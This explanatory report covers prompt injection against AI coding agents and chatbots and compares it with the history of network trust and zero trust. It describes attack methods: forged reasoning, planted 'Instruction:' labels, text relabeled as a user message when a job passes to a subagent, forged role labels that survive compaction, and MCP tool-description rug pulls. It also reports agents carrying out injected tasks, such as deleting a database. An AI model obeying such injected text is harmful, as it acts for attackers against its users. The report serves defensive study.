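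Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest. Ye and colleagues found that the user score still predicted success in a regression that included the role each version claimed. This suggests the link isn't only due to claims to be the user raising the score and helping the attack for some separate reason. The score's coefficient was 6.01, so an increase of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

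Another attack by Ye and colleagues imitates the model's own reasoning, which models usually act on without re-examining it. The attack worked in 60 percent of attempts with absurd justifications and 63 percent with plausible ones, so success apparently did not depend on the quality of the argument. When a language model rewrote each forged passage in ordinary prose but kept its argument, success fell from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's average reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 percent. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68 percent, lower than the original imitation, perhaps because the imitation was denser in phrases typical of such reasoning.

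### Shortcuts learned in training

Training a model to respect roles does not necessarily teach it to recognize them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on data built according to the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues. The system message described a service and the requests it should refuse. The researchers then added a sentence, either to the user message or to the system message itself, telling the model to ignore these restrictions. A model that recognizes roles should refuse less often when the system message lifts its own restrictions. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100 percent of requests when the sentence was in the user message and 74 percent when it was in the system message. After the training, it refused 99.8 and 99.2 percent, so the sentence's position made almost no difference.

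To find out what models learn instead, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user message could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. The correct response always treated it as material. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't do well on the attacks in the test by memorizing them.

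On one set of attacks that try to extract the system prompt, the share of correct responses rose from 10 to 90 percent. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this shortcut, and on a harder set of extraction attacks the share of correct responses rose from 33 to 96 percent.

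The model still relied on another shortcut, treating whatever came closest to the start of the text as the privileged instruction, much as gpt-oss-20b's system score depended on position. When harmless general sentences, such as a reminder to be truthful, came before the main instruction in the system message, the model became much more likely to follow the user's attack. On a test built to study this effect, accuracy fell from 100 percent to below 50. The same sentences did much less damage after the main instruction. Inserting blank tokens before the instruction also caused failures, which suggests that the main problem was the instruction's position rather than the content of the sentences.

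More training examples can weaken this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expect others to take its place because the format separates roles with only a few label tokens. To fix this, they change the position numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. If the system message occupies positions 0 to 8, the user message normally starts at position 9. They start it at *d* + 9 instead, where *d* is a fixed gap, and fine-tune the model with this numbering. The order within each message stays the same, but the position number of every user token now also indicates its role, and an outsider can't change the numbering by typing.

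Wang and colleagues report that this repair substantially improved role separation and made the models rely less on the shortcuts. Their experiments used small models and only two roles, and the user role never contained legitimate instructions, which simplifies the problem considerably. Edelman and colleagues add that no one has tested this repair, or related proposals that give each token a separate role signal, against attacks that imitate the role labels.

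### Labels that change what a model accepts as fact

Style and position affect whether a model follows instructions in a text. Ordinary words before a text can also affect whether the model treats the text as true. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave four models 500 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a statement that one of the wrong options was the answer. Only the word introducing the statement changed. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave that wrong answer.

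| Word before the statement | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6 | 74.8 | 81.2 | 85.4 |
| no label | 72.4 | 44.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 |
| "Example:" | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4 percent of the questions correctly without any planted statement, so in most cases it gave up an answer it could have found. These labels are plain words within one message, so anyone who can write into the context can write them.

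The largest figure doesn't measure belief alone, since a model may treat "Instruction: The answer is B" as an order to answer B. "Reference:" is a cleaner test, and GPT-5.5 adopted 80.2 percent of the wrong answers under that label. This is only 8 points more than with no label, and "Evidence:" made almost no difference. Words that suggest a good source therefore added little to GPT-5.5's already high adoption rate, while "Example:" removed most of it. Even a label with no meaning can have an effect. In Llama-3-8B, the made-up word "Zorple:" produced the highest adoption rate of all, 88.4 percent.

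The effect also depends on the task. Adoption fell almost to zero on arithmetic problems that the models had to work through. Multiple-choice questions with a stated answer make copying easy, and a reader might reasonably take the answer for a hint from whoever set the test. But an agent paying an invoice is in a similar position, because it has to copy the account number and can't calculate the right one.

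Relabeling can also make a model more critical. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen on a small sample of 30 math problems that it had got wrong. When the model was shown its own claim, unchanged but labeled as a record from memory, it corrected the error 70 percent of the time, 53 percentage points above the baseline condition.

### From a readable signal to a cause

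Ye and colleagues argue that role confusion causes prompt injection to succeed. Their rewriting experiment shows that wording has a large causal effect on success. It doesn't show that wording works by changing the role signal, because a rewrite can also change other things, such as how confident the text sounds. The probe results are correlations. They cover four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 agent attacks used only the smallest. A linear probe also finds only information that the network stores in a simple enough form. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, for example, a probe on the final layer couldn't predict which errors the model would correct, although relabeling strongly affected the corrections.

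A more direct test is to change the signal inside the network and see whether the behavior changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable*, mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained a probe to distinguish commands the model should carry out from identical commands it should only summarize. The probe ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data 92 percent of the time, even when cues such as quotation marks were misleading. They then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools, and replaced the part of one prompt's hidden state that lay along the role signal with the corresponding part from the other. This never changed the model's choice of tool when done in layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82 to 98 percent of cases when done in layers 18 to 22.

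So the signal can affect behavior, at least in the later layers. But when Yu and colleagues reduced the same signal during simulated attacks on an agent, the attack success rate stayed near its starting level of 34.6 percent. A different adjustment they derived by comparing successful and failed attacks lowered the rate to 21.2 percent. The difference between successful and failed attacks evidently involved more than the distinction between instructions and data that the probe had learned.

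*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10 percent of conflicts with the user. A probe predicted from the hidden states which side the model would follow with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and how the prompts were worded. Adding a suitable signal to the hidden states raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 percent on four kinds of conflict. Adding the signal that best separated the outcomes raised it only to about 16 percent.

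Other internal signals can track successful attacks better than role scores do. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such signals on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Their version of the role probe ranked a successful attack above a harmless text 82 percent of the time on Qwen and 80 percent on Gemma. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task did so 95 percent of the time on Qwen and 89 percent on Gemma. Role confusion may be one cause of this shift in attention, but an attack could also cause it without imitating anyone.

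Some failures happen after the model has recognized the danger. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on the small model Qwen3-8B. It examined 634 steps in which an agent had encountered an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47 percent of those steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. Better recognition of roles would not have prevented those failures.

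### Better recognition, or more attacks remembered

*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that the leading commercial models can now mostly resist forged reasoning, an attack that worked on every model the researchers tested in late 2025. The models seem to have learned to detect text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning. Because this still depends on style, a better imitation might get through.

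Ye and colleagues see a drawback in this kind of defense. If a model can't use the label to tell its own reasoning from a forgery, it has to distrust both, and so gets less use out of its real reasoning. Similarly, a model that resists data theft by distrusting every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its own user. Some suspicion is sensible even when the source is certain, since users make mistakes too, but it can't replace identifying who made the request.

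Learned patterns would also explain a result that otherwise fits the theory poorly. In Ye and colleagues' first agent experiment, plain commands hidden in web pages were worded like user requests, but they succeeded in only 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b. If sounding like the user were enough, more of them should have worked. Ye and colleagues argue that models have learned to spot common attacks of this type, and that forged reasoning, which raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent, worked because it was new.

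Edelman and colleagues tested newer commercial models with injected text that imitated both a user's style and the formatting of a user message. To separate role confusion from ordinary refusals, they compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it directly and when the request came from a tool. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6 percent of direct requests and 29.7 percent of injected ones. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8 and 47.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 34.8 and 22.0 percent. For most of the models, the true source made little difference to whether they complied. The test favored the attacker, because the tools passed the text on unchanged, whereas a careful developer might remove or alter some characters.

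When Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a given passage, Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but often fell for imitated formatting, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. A model can therefore resist one kind of imitation very well without having learned to rely on the real labels.

Their training experiments show how this can happen. They built a two-layer model and trained it on simplified conversations, where it learned to infer the speaker from the content. When they then trained it to resist misleading content, it switched to looking for the nearest role name, whether or not a genuine special token came with it, and attacks that used fake formatting began to work. Fine-tuning the much larger Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. Training against misleading content protected the model from new examples of that kind, but its accuracy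 against imitated labels rose only to 36.2 percent, and imitations of its own label format still fooled it. Training against imitated labels did not protect it from misleading content.

The evidence so far suggests that models judge who is speaking from learned patterns and don't recognize the speaker reliably, though the real role labels do influence them. He et al., for instance, saw GPT-5.5 refuse to start a malicious server when the request came in a tool result, then start it when the harness delivered the request as a user message. Models appear to combine the label with other cues, and an attacker who supplies enough of those cues can outweigh the label.

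Unlike the model, the harness can always identify the role it assigned to a text. Edelman and colleagues use this in a detector that compares the true role with the role a probe reads from the model's hidden states, and raises an alarm if part of a tool result registers as user text. The probe worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens, which contain no style to learn from. It separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on actual attacks. Asking the model who had sent a passage also worked, but failed when the injected text told the model how to answer. The detector needs access to the hidden states, and it catches only text that the model mistakes for another role's, so it would miss a false account number in an invoice.

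## How software moves text into more trusted roles

A detector that compares the model's impression of a text's role with the harness's label relies on that label being correct. The label can be wrong when a harness copies text from one context into another, for example when one agent hands a job to a second, because the copy can get a more trusted label than the original had. If an attacker wrote the text, a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will then follow the attacker's instructions.

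### From a file to a user message

The case of the malicious server, which GPT-5.5 refused to start in one test by He and colleagues and started in another, shows how this happens. GPT-5.5 was running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a software project under an attacker's control. A file in the project contained the request to start the server, whose code openly allowed outsiders to run commands on the machine. In the test where the server started, the request moved in four steps:

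1. The main agent read the file with a tool, so the request entered its context in the tool role.
2. The main agent passed the job to a subagent, a second agent with a fresh context of its own.
3. The harness built the subagent's context and put the job in a user message, where a person's request would normally be.
4. The subagent started the server.

In the test without a subagent, the main agent refused after inspecting the server's code. The subagent behaved as trained, because the request really was in the user role. The harness supplied the genuine user label, so the attacker didn't need to imitate a user's style or formatting.

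The label may not explain the whole difference. A fresh context also leaves out whatever the main agent has learned about the project, so the subagent may have had less reason to be suspicious.

### Origin level and assigned level

He and colleagues describe such cases with three levels of authority:

> tool < user < system-effective

The system-effective level covers everything a harness places above ordinary user messages, including system prompts, developer messages and the standing instructions of custom subagents. These texts don't all rank equally, but each can constrain a user's request.

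For a piece of content *c*, the origin level *P*(*c*) is the level at which *c* first enters the agent. It never changes. Each time the harness builds a context that includes *c*, it assigns *c* a level, written *P*ₕₐᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾(*c*) for the *k*th time. Escalation has occurred if

> *P*ₕₐᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾(*c*) > *P*(*c*)

In the Codex case, the origin level was tool and the assigned level in the subagent's context was user.

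Some escalation is legitimate. If a user asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide and the agent delegates one of the steps, text from the guide moves from tool level to user level with the user's approval. A harness that blocked all escalation would also block much ordinary delegation.

The definition also doesn't cover some attacks, because the origin level depends on where a text first appears, not who wrote it. An instruction file has the origin level tool if an agent opens it with a reading tool, but user or system-effective if the harness loads it at startup, even if an attacker wrote every line. By this definition, no escalation occurs when the harness loads the file, but the attacker's text still has the higher authority.

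### Where products put the same kind of file

Products differ in which texts start at a high level. The table lists the placements that He and colleagues found in six coding agents. A skill is a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, which the agent opens when it needs them.

| Text | At user level | At system-effective level |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Qwen Code, Kimi, OpenCode |
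| Skill | full text, once invoked | name and description |
| Configuration of a custom subagent | – | once installed |
| Stored goal | Claude Code, Codex, Kimi; Gemini CLI and OpenCode with plugins | – |
| Scheduled task | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, Kimi; OpenCode with a plugin | – |

Codex, Kimi and OpenCode all read a file called AGENTS.md. Codex gives it the same rank as the user's request, while Kimi and OpenCode rank it above the request. The person who writes the file may not know which product will read it, or therefore how much authority it will have.

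Stored goals and scheduled tasks return to the context later as if the user had just typed them. In Qwen Code, however, the harness only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the text with a tool.

Much of the text at user level does not come from a user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex combines instructions from several sources into one user message, then adds another that describes the working directory and the command-line program in use. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that Claude Code delivers its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message right after the system prompt. If a user asks Claude to "remember" a rule, Claude adds it to the file, so text that the model wrote in one session can return in the next as a user message.

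Efficiency is also a consideration in these designs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, Hermes, adds the instruction files of individual folders to tool results. This gives them less authority than a project-wide instruction file has in the six products above, and leaves the start of the prompt unchanged so the provider can reuse earlier computation. Hermes also scans every instruction file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

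*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes each source of context by its content, its role and its scope, which is a single session, one project or all of a user's projects. A tool result disappears when the session ends, but if an attacker gets the agent to copy it into a memory file in the user's home directory, the harness may load it into every later project, somewhat like an intruder spreading from one machine to others in a network.

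Li and colleagues built an analysis program that reads a harness's code, runs the harness to confirm which sources it loads, and then tries attacks. In 12 widely used harnesses, it found 282 sources through which an attacker's text could gain a higher role or a wider scope. These sources include file-system listings and the notes that programmers attach to their changes. The count shows how many places a developer would have to check, but not how often attackers could exploit each one in practice.

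### Results before and after relabeling

He and colleagues set 13 objectives for an attacker, such as stealing a key, deleting a database or gaining remote access to the machine. They left the malicious code readable so that the models had a fair chance of recognizing it. As a baseline, they tried three known attacks in which the text stayed at tool level, including imitations of the model's reasoning and of user messages. They then tested attacks in which the harness presented the text to a subagent as the user's. They tried each attack up to ten times per objective.

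| Product and model | Objectives reached by the best tool-level attack | Objectives reached after relabeling | Success per attempt with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
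| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The rates per attempt include attempts in which the text never reached the user role. Claude Code took about 41 attempts to reach the 13 objectives. In about 28 of them, the main agent didn't pass on the malicious task. In the other 13 it did, and the subagent carried out the task every time. Across the six products, attacks succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time once the text had the user label. Nearly all the failed attempts failed at the main agent, which still received the text as a tool result.

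In one case, a Claude Code subagent ran a script that deleted the application's database, then warned about the deletion and asked whether it was intended. Automated permission reviewers, models that approve or block an agent's actions, also failed in all three products that have them, because they treated the relabeled text as the user's consent.

The jump from 0 to 13 overstates the effect of the label, because the baseline used existing attacks, while He and colleagues designed the relabeling attacks for these products. But the result doesn't depend on subagents. The researchers also tested four combinations of product and mechanism in which stored goals or scheduled tasks did the relabeling, and the attacks achieved all 13 objectives in each.

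They also got an attacker's text one level higher, into the standing instructions of a custom subagent. When these instructions described the harmful behavior openly, the subagents carried out between 7 and all 13 of the objectives in five of the products. In Claude Code they carried out none, apparently because the model treated the requested changes as unrelated to the user's task. When the instructions didn't spell out the harm, the attack achieved all 13 objectives in every product. Checking the content of a privileged instruction can evidently protect a model, but only if the content shows what the instruction will do.

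### What summaries and memories lose

An agent that works for long enough fills its context window. The harness then has a model summarize the conversation and replaces the conversation with the summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found that in some harnesses this step can turn an outsider's text into an instruction from the user.

These harnesses convert the conversation into a single plain text for the summarizing model and mark each speaker with an ordinary written label. Outsiders can type these labels, unlike a provider's special tokens, and the harnesses don't alter text in files or web pages that looks like one. If an outsider puts the user's label before a sentence, an accurate summarizer records that sentence among the user's wishes. The harness then puts the summary into the next context as a user message.

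Dabirsiaghi tested the summarization prompts and conversion methods of nine harnesses. In the five that flatten the conversation in this way, including OpenCode, Cline and Aider, the summary attributed the forged instruction to the user in 87 to 100 percent of trials. This never happened in the four that keep each message's role as a separate field, including Codex and Gemini CLI. Their summaries often still included the outsider's text, but attributed it to a document the agent had read. The models were similar in both groups, so the difference came from the harness.

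The agent didn't always act on a forged instruction that reached the summary. It nearly always did so with short conversations, but in about 20 to 40 percent of trials with full contexts, which is when real products compact. These trials used a simplified agent that ran commands without asking for approval. In a live test of one complete product, pi, the rate was about 50 percent, compared with zero in otherwise identical sessions without the forged line.

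Long-term memory can cause a similar loss without any forged label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) considers an agent that reads outside material during one task, rewrites it as a memory, and relies on that memory in a later task. This rewriting can turn a suggestion from a web page into a user preference or a confirmed procedure. Filters that remove suspicious phrases may not help, because the rewritten sentence can be ordinary.

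Suppose the invoice agent reads an email with false bank details and stores them as "the printing company's account". A month later, it checks a new invoice against its memory and finds that the account numbers match, because both came from the attacker.

### When the privileged text itself changes

In the cases so far, text moved into a more trusted role than the one it started in. Someone can also tamper with text that is already in a highly trusted role.

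Grok is xAI's chatbot on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot. xAI said the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies.

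xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it "was circumvented in this incident". The company promised further checks on its own employees, which implies that one of them had made the change. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unauthorized modification too.

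Grok could not detect the problem from its context. The text was in the role where xAI's instructions belong, and no escalation took place under He and colleagues' definition. Only xAI's internal records could show that the person who changed the prompt was not authorized to.

Tool descriptions have a similar weakness, except that the person who changes them usually works for another company. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a server offers tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool. Syed and Yasaei's experiment showed that text in a description can be very influential.

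Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, which is known as a rug pull. Users often see only a simplified version of the description, while the model reads all of it. *ETDI* (2025) explains that the change goes unnoticed because the software usually doesn't check a tool's full definition again after the user has approved it, typically by name. Nearly a year later, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, found that current clients still did not alert users to such changes.

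Microsoft describes how this could happen in a finance department. An agent that handles suppliers' invoices uses an outside tool to validate bank details, which the team approved without a separate security review. The tool's developer later changes its description but not its name or visible summary. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the new description, gathers financial records that the analyst didn't ask about, and sends them to the tool along with the request. The analyst gets a plausible answer. Each action stays within the agent's normal permissions, so ordinary alerts may not go off.

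### Proposed fixes and vendors' responses

The fault in compaction is the simplest to fix. Harnesses can keep roles in separate fields, as four of the nine already do, or alter anything in outside text that looks like a role label before they flatten the conversation. Dabirsiaghi also tested a program that compares the summary's claims about the user with the user's real messages, which the harness still has in memory. It caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2 percent of the legitimate content. An instruction telling the summarizer to beware of injected text stopped only 13 to 25 percent, probably because the harness has already mixed up the speakers by the time the summarizer reads the text.

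*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes that a stored memory should never have more authority than its source. To enforce this, a harness has to keep a record of the source through every rewrite. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a related principle to delegation. It says that each agent should receive narrower permissions than the one above it, and that the system should check every privileged action against the user's current authority rather than accept another agent's request as proof.

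Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the delegation problem, in which a subagent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, "so tasks look fully authorized". Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore examines a task before the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still see that an agent chose it. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its actions and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem. This reviewer was one of the three that He and colleagues got past, so the protection works at best some of the time.

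Invariant Labs recommends locking each tool to one version and storing a hash of its description. The hash is a short value that changes if anyone edits the text, so the software can refuse a changed description until somebody approves it. But a hash can't show that the original description was safe, and it doesn't cover the tool's code, which the developer can change without editing the description. Microsoft advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and review changes to them just as strictly.

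After the Grok incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the software-sharing site GitHub. IT-Online reports that the public can review and comment on every change there. Publication makes it easier to notice changes made through the normal process, but it doesn't by itself prove that the running system uses the published text.

Li and colleagues reported their attacks to the makers of all 12 harnesses. Some, including the makers of Codex and Gemini CLI, have released new versions to reduce the risk. The paper by He and colleagues proposes no remedy and reports no response from vendors. Its attacks still reached every objective on later versions of Codex and Gemini CLI than the ones Li and colleagues tested, but it isn't clear whether those versions already included the changes.

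## How networks came to trust location, and why it failed

Computer networks trusted messages because of where they came from long before language models did. In the 1980s, many universities and research laboratories used the Unix operating system. Two of its programs, rlogin and rsh, let people log in to one machine from another without typing a password. The receiving machine accepted the request if it appeared to come from a machine on its trusted list.

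### Trust by address

Data crosses the internet in packets, small units that each carry a source address and a destination address. Margolin (1990), in *How safe is rlogin protocol ?*, explained the checks that rlogin made before it accepted a user:

1. The source address had to belong to a machine on the list.
2. The connection had to use a port number between 512 and 1023, which Unix allows only the administrator's programs to do.
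3. If both conditions held, the receiving machine accepted whatever user name the other machine supplied.

The receiving machine therefore relied on the other machine to check who the user was. Margolin thought this "relatively safe" if the list contained only Unix machines with trustworthy administrators. A personal computer on the same network was a risk, because its owner could use any port and claim another machine's address.

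The sender fills in the source address. The routers that pass a packet along mostly examine only its destination, as *Attack Class*, an account of address spoofing, points out, so a packet with a false source address still arrives. The reply goes to the machine that really has the address, and this seemed to offer some protection. To open a connection under TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable connections, a client *C* and a server *S* exchange three messages:

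> *C* → *S*: the client's starting number
>
> *S* → *C*: the server's starting number, and confirmation of the client's
>
> *C* → *S*: confirmation of the server's number

An impostor never sees the second message, so they have to guess the server's number to send the third. In 1985, Robert Morris of Bell Labs described how predictable that number was in Berkeley's version of Unix. His colleague Steven Bellovin analyzed this and many related attacks in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989). Under the official specification, the number rose about 250,000 times a second, but machines that followed it would still have been vulnerable. An attacker who could estimate the network's delay to within 10 milliseconds would have had only about 2,500 values to choose from, and Bellovin thought such an attacker was almost certain to succeed within a day.

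Bellovin judged authentication by source address "all but worthless". In *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* (2004), which reprints the paper with his comments, he traced the flaw to an assumption that TCP's sequence numbers had security properties. They were designed to keep track of data, not to prove who sent it. The role labels in a language model's context were not originally a security measure either.

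Bellovin also learned of an attack that needed no guessing. The Berkeley programs looked up the name for a source address and checked that name against the list. But whoever owns a block of addresses controls the names this lookup returns, so an attacker could send a request from their own address and have the lookup return the name of a trusted machine. The remedy was to look up the address for that name as well and check that it matched the source address.

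### The attack of Christmas 1994

On December 25, 1994, an intruder used Morris's method against the home computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Farrow calls this the first known use of the technique, nearly ten years after Morris described it (*Sequence Number Attacks*, 1995). The intruder impersonated a server that one of Shimomura's workstations trusted, and Farrow regards this trust as the real weakness.

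Bellovin attributes the attack to Kevin Mitnick, a fugitive hacker whom Shimomura helped track down the following February, but this attribution is doubtful. According to *Criminal Exploits of Super Hacker Described as More Myth Than Fact*, in the Los Angeles Times, three books on the case agreed that Mitnick must have had help, and one of the writers was almost certain that somebody else had broken in.

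Other sites reported similar attacks. In January 1995, the CERT Coordination Center's *IP Spoofing Attacks and Hijacked Terminal Connections* recommended a filter at the border of the network that drops any packet arriving from outside with an inside source address. The filter works because an outsider can forge a packet's source address but not the connection on which it reaches the router. Inside the network, trust still depended on addresses, so one machine could impersonate another.

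### Firewalls and the soft center

A firewall stands between two networks and lets through only the traffic its rules allow. Perimeter defense means guarding a network's border this way and trusting what is inside. The approach appealed to large organizations because they could not keep every machine secure. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) reports that a check of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs found more than 300 with at least one known security hole.

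AT&T had put a single guarded machine between its internal network and the internet. In 1988 this gateway kept out the Internet worm, a program that spread itself from machine to machine, because it ran neither of the two programs that the worm exploited. AT&T also had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and the worm didn't get in that way only because, by luck, the few machines at the other end shut down before it could cross.

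Cheswick acknowledged that the gateway left the internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". If the worm had infected the gateway, it could have reached them. His replacement gateway therefore used two machines. The outer one faced the internet and held nothing secret, since Cheswick assumed that someone might break into it. A private link connected it to an inner machine, which offered it only three services: mail delivery to approved machines, logins and logging. To log in from outside, a user had to answer a random challenge with a hand-held device that cost about $50. Most internal machines still did not rely on the inner machine to authenticate users, and required a password of their own.

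Later commercial firewalls made trust in location an explicit setting. John Kindervag, who installed firewalls before he coined the term zero trust, described the setting to Rick Howard in *The current state of zero trust* (2024). Each interface, the firewall's connection to one network, had a trust level from 0 to 100, with the internal network at one end of the scale and the internet at the other. Buffer zones, which held machines such as public web servers, each needed a different number in between, so an engineer with two of them might pick 49 and 51. By default, traffic from the trusted interface to the untrusted one needed no rule.

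Kindervag added rules for outgoing traffic anyway, because an intruder who got inside could otherwise send data out unnoticed. Colleagues told him this could not happen and that the manufacturer had not designed the product to work that way. His answer to the numbering problem was to set every interface to zero, which is where the name zero trust comes from.

### A real address with a hostile occupant

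Trusting a location means assuming both that a request comes from where it seems to come from and that whoever is there deserves the trust. Address spoofing can make the first assumption false, but better authentication can largely restore it. Bellovin recommended cryptographic methods, in which a machine proves that it holds a secret key. These methods don't help with the second assumption, because an intruder who has taken over a trusted machine sends from its real address and can often use its keys too.

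The CERT advisory of 1995 describes intruders who gained full control of a machine and then took over connections that its users had already opened to other machines. Even one-time passwords offered no protection, because the users had entered them before the intruders took over.

Bellovin argued in 2004 that proving where an email came from might slow down some fraudsters but would not stop spammers who used their own addresses. He concluded that the crucial question is often authorization, meaning whether a known party is allowed to perform a certain action.

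Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from one machine inside a network to others. According to Forrester's *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), the older approach assumed that an intruder probably could not stay in a network for long or move from area to area. That was optimistic. If 300 of 1,300 machines have a known hole, as in Cheswick's figures, an intruder who can reach ten of them at random will find at least one vulnerable machine about 93 percent of the time. NIST's guide *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) says that once attackers breach the perimeter, further lateral movement is "unhindered". That is too strong for a network like AT&T's, where most machines required their own passwords, but it describes the risk of relying on the perimeter alone.

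Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions into large companies in 2009. Google announced in January 2010 that attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and that at least twenty other companies had been targets. In April, the New York Times reported, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the investigation, that the intrusion at Google began when an employee in China followed a link to a malicious website. The attackers used that employee's computer to reach the computers of software developers at the California headquarters, and then a store of the company's program code. If this account is right, the attackers were working from employees' real machines, so they did not need to forge an inside address. Google published few technical details, so it is hard to say how much the attackers relied on trust in location and how much on stolen passwords.

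Guarding a network's border doesn't stop insiders, who are already past it. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. The job gave him access to the passwords and subscription codes of the bureaus' clients. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the company in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002. Neither his former employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford Motor Credit, a customer, discovered the scheme from its bills and from consumers' complaints. The US government estimated the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million.

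Kindervag uses the case to argue against trusting the internal network, but it also shows the limits of passwords. The downloads continued after Cummings had left, apparently because the codes still worked. Asking for a password instead of trusting a location would not have stopped them. To stop them, the bureaus would have had to cancel old codes or notice that one client was ordering far more reports than it needed.

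### From the Jericho Forum to zero trust

The first organized campaign against perimeter defense came from companies that bought security products. Corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004 and called their idea de-perimeterisation (Howells, *World without frontiers*). *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005) sets out the group's reasoning. Companies organized security as "a series of concentric walls" around a private network. This assumed that an organization owns the equipment it uses and that everyone who needs access belongs to an organization. Outsourcing, home offices and online trade between companies were making both assumptions false.

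The Jericho Forum's *Commandments* of 2007 turned this into principles. Devices should be able to protect themselves on an untrusted network, and access to data should depend on attributes of the data itself. One commandment reads "Assume context at your peril", where context means the environment a security product was designed for. The group still allowed the level of trust to vary with location, along with the type of transaction, the user's role and the risk.

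Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, credits the Jericho Forum in an endnote but makes a different argument. The Forum mainly complained that the border no longer enclosed the people and machines a company worked with. Kindervag argued that a company could not trust the inside of its network even where the border was intact. Cheswick had described the "soft chewy center" as a limitation, but by 2010, Kindervag writes, it was part of the profession's motto, which compared a good network to an M&M. Firewalls came with ports labeled "trusted" and "untrusted", and he saw no sound way to decide which network should be labeled "trusted".

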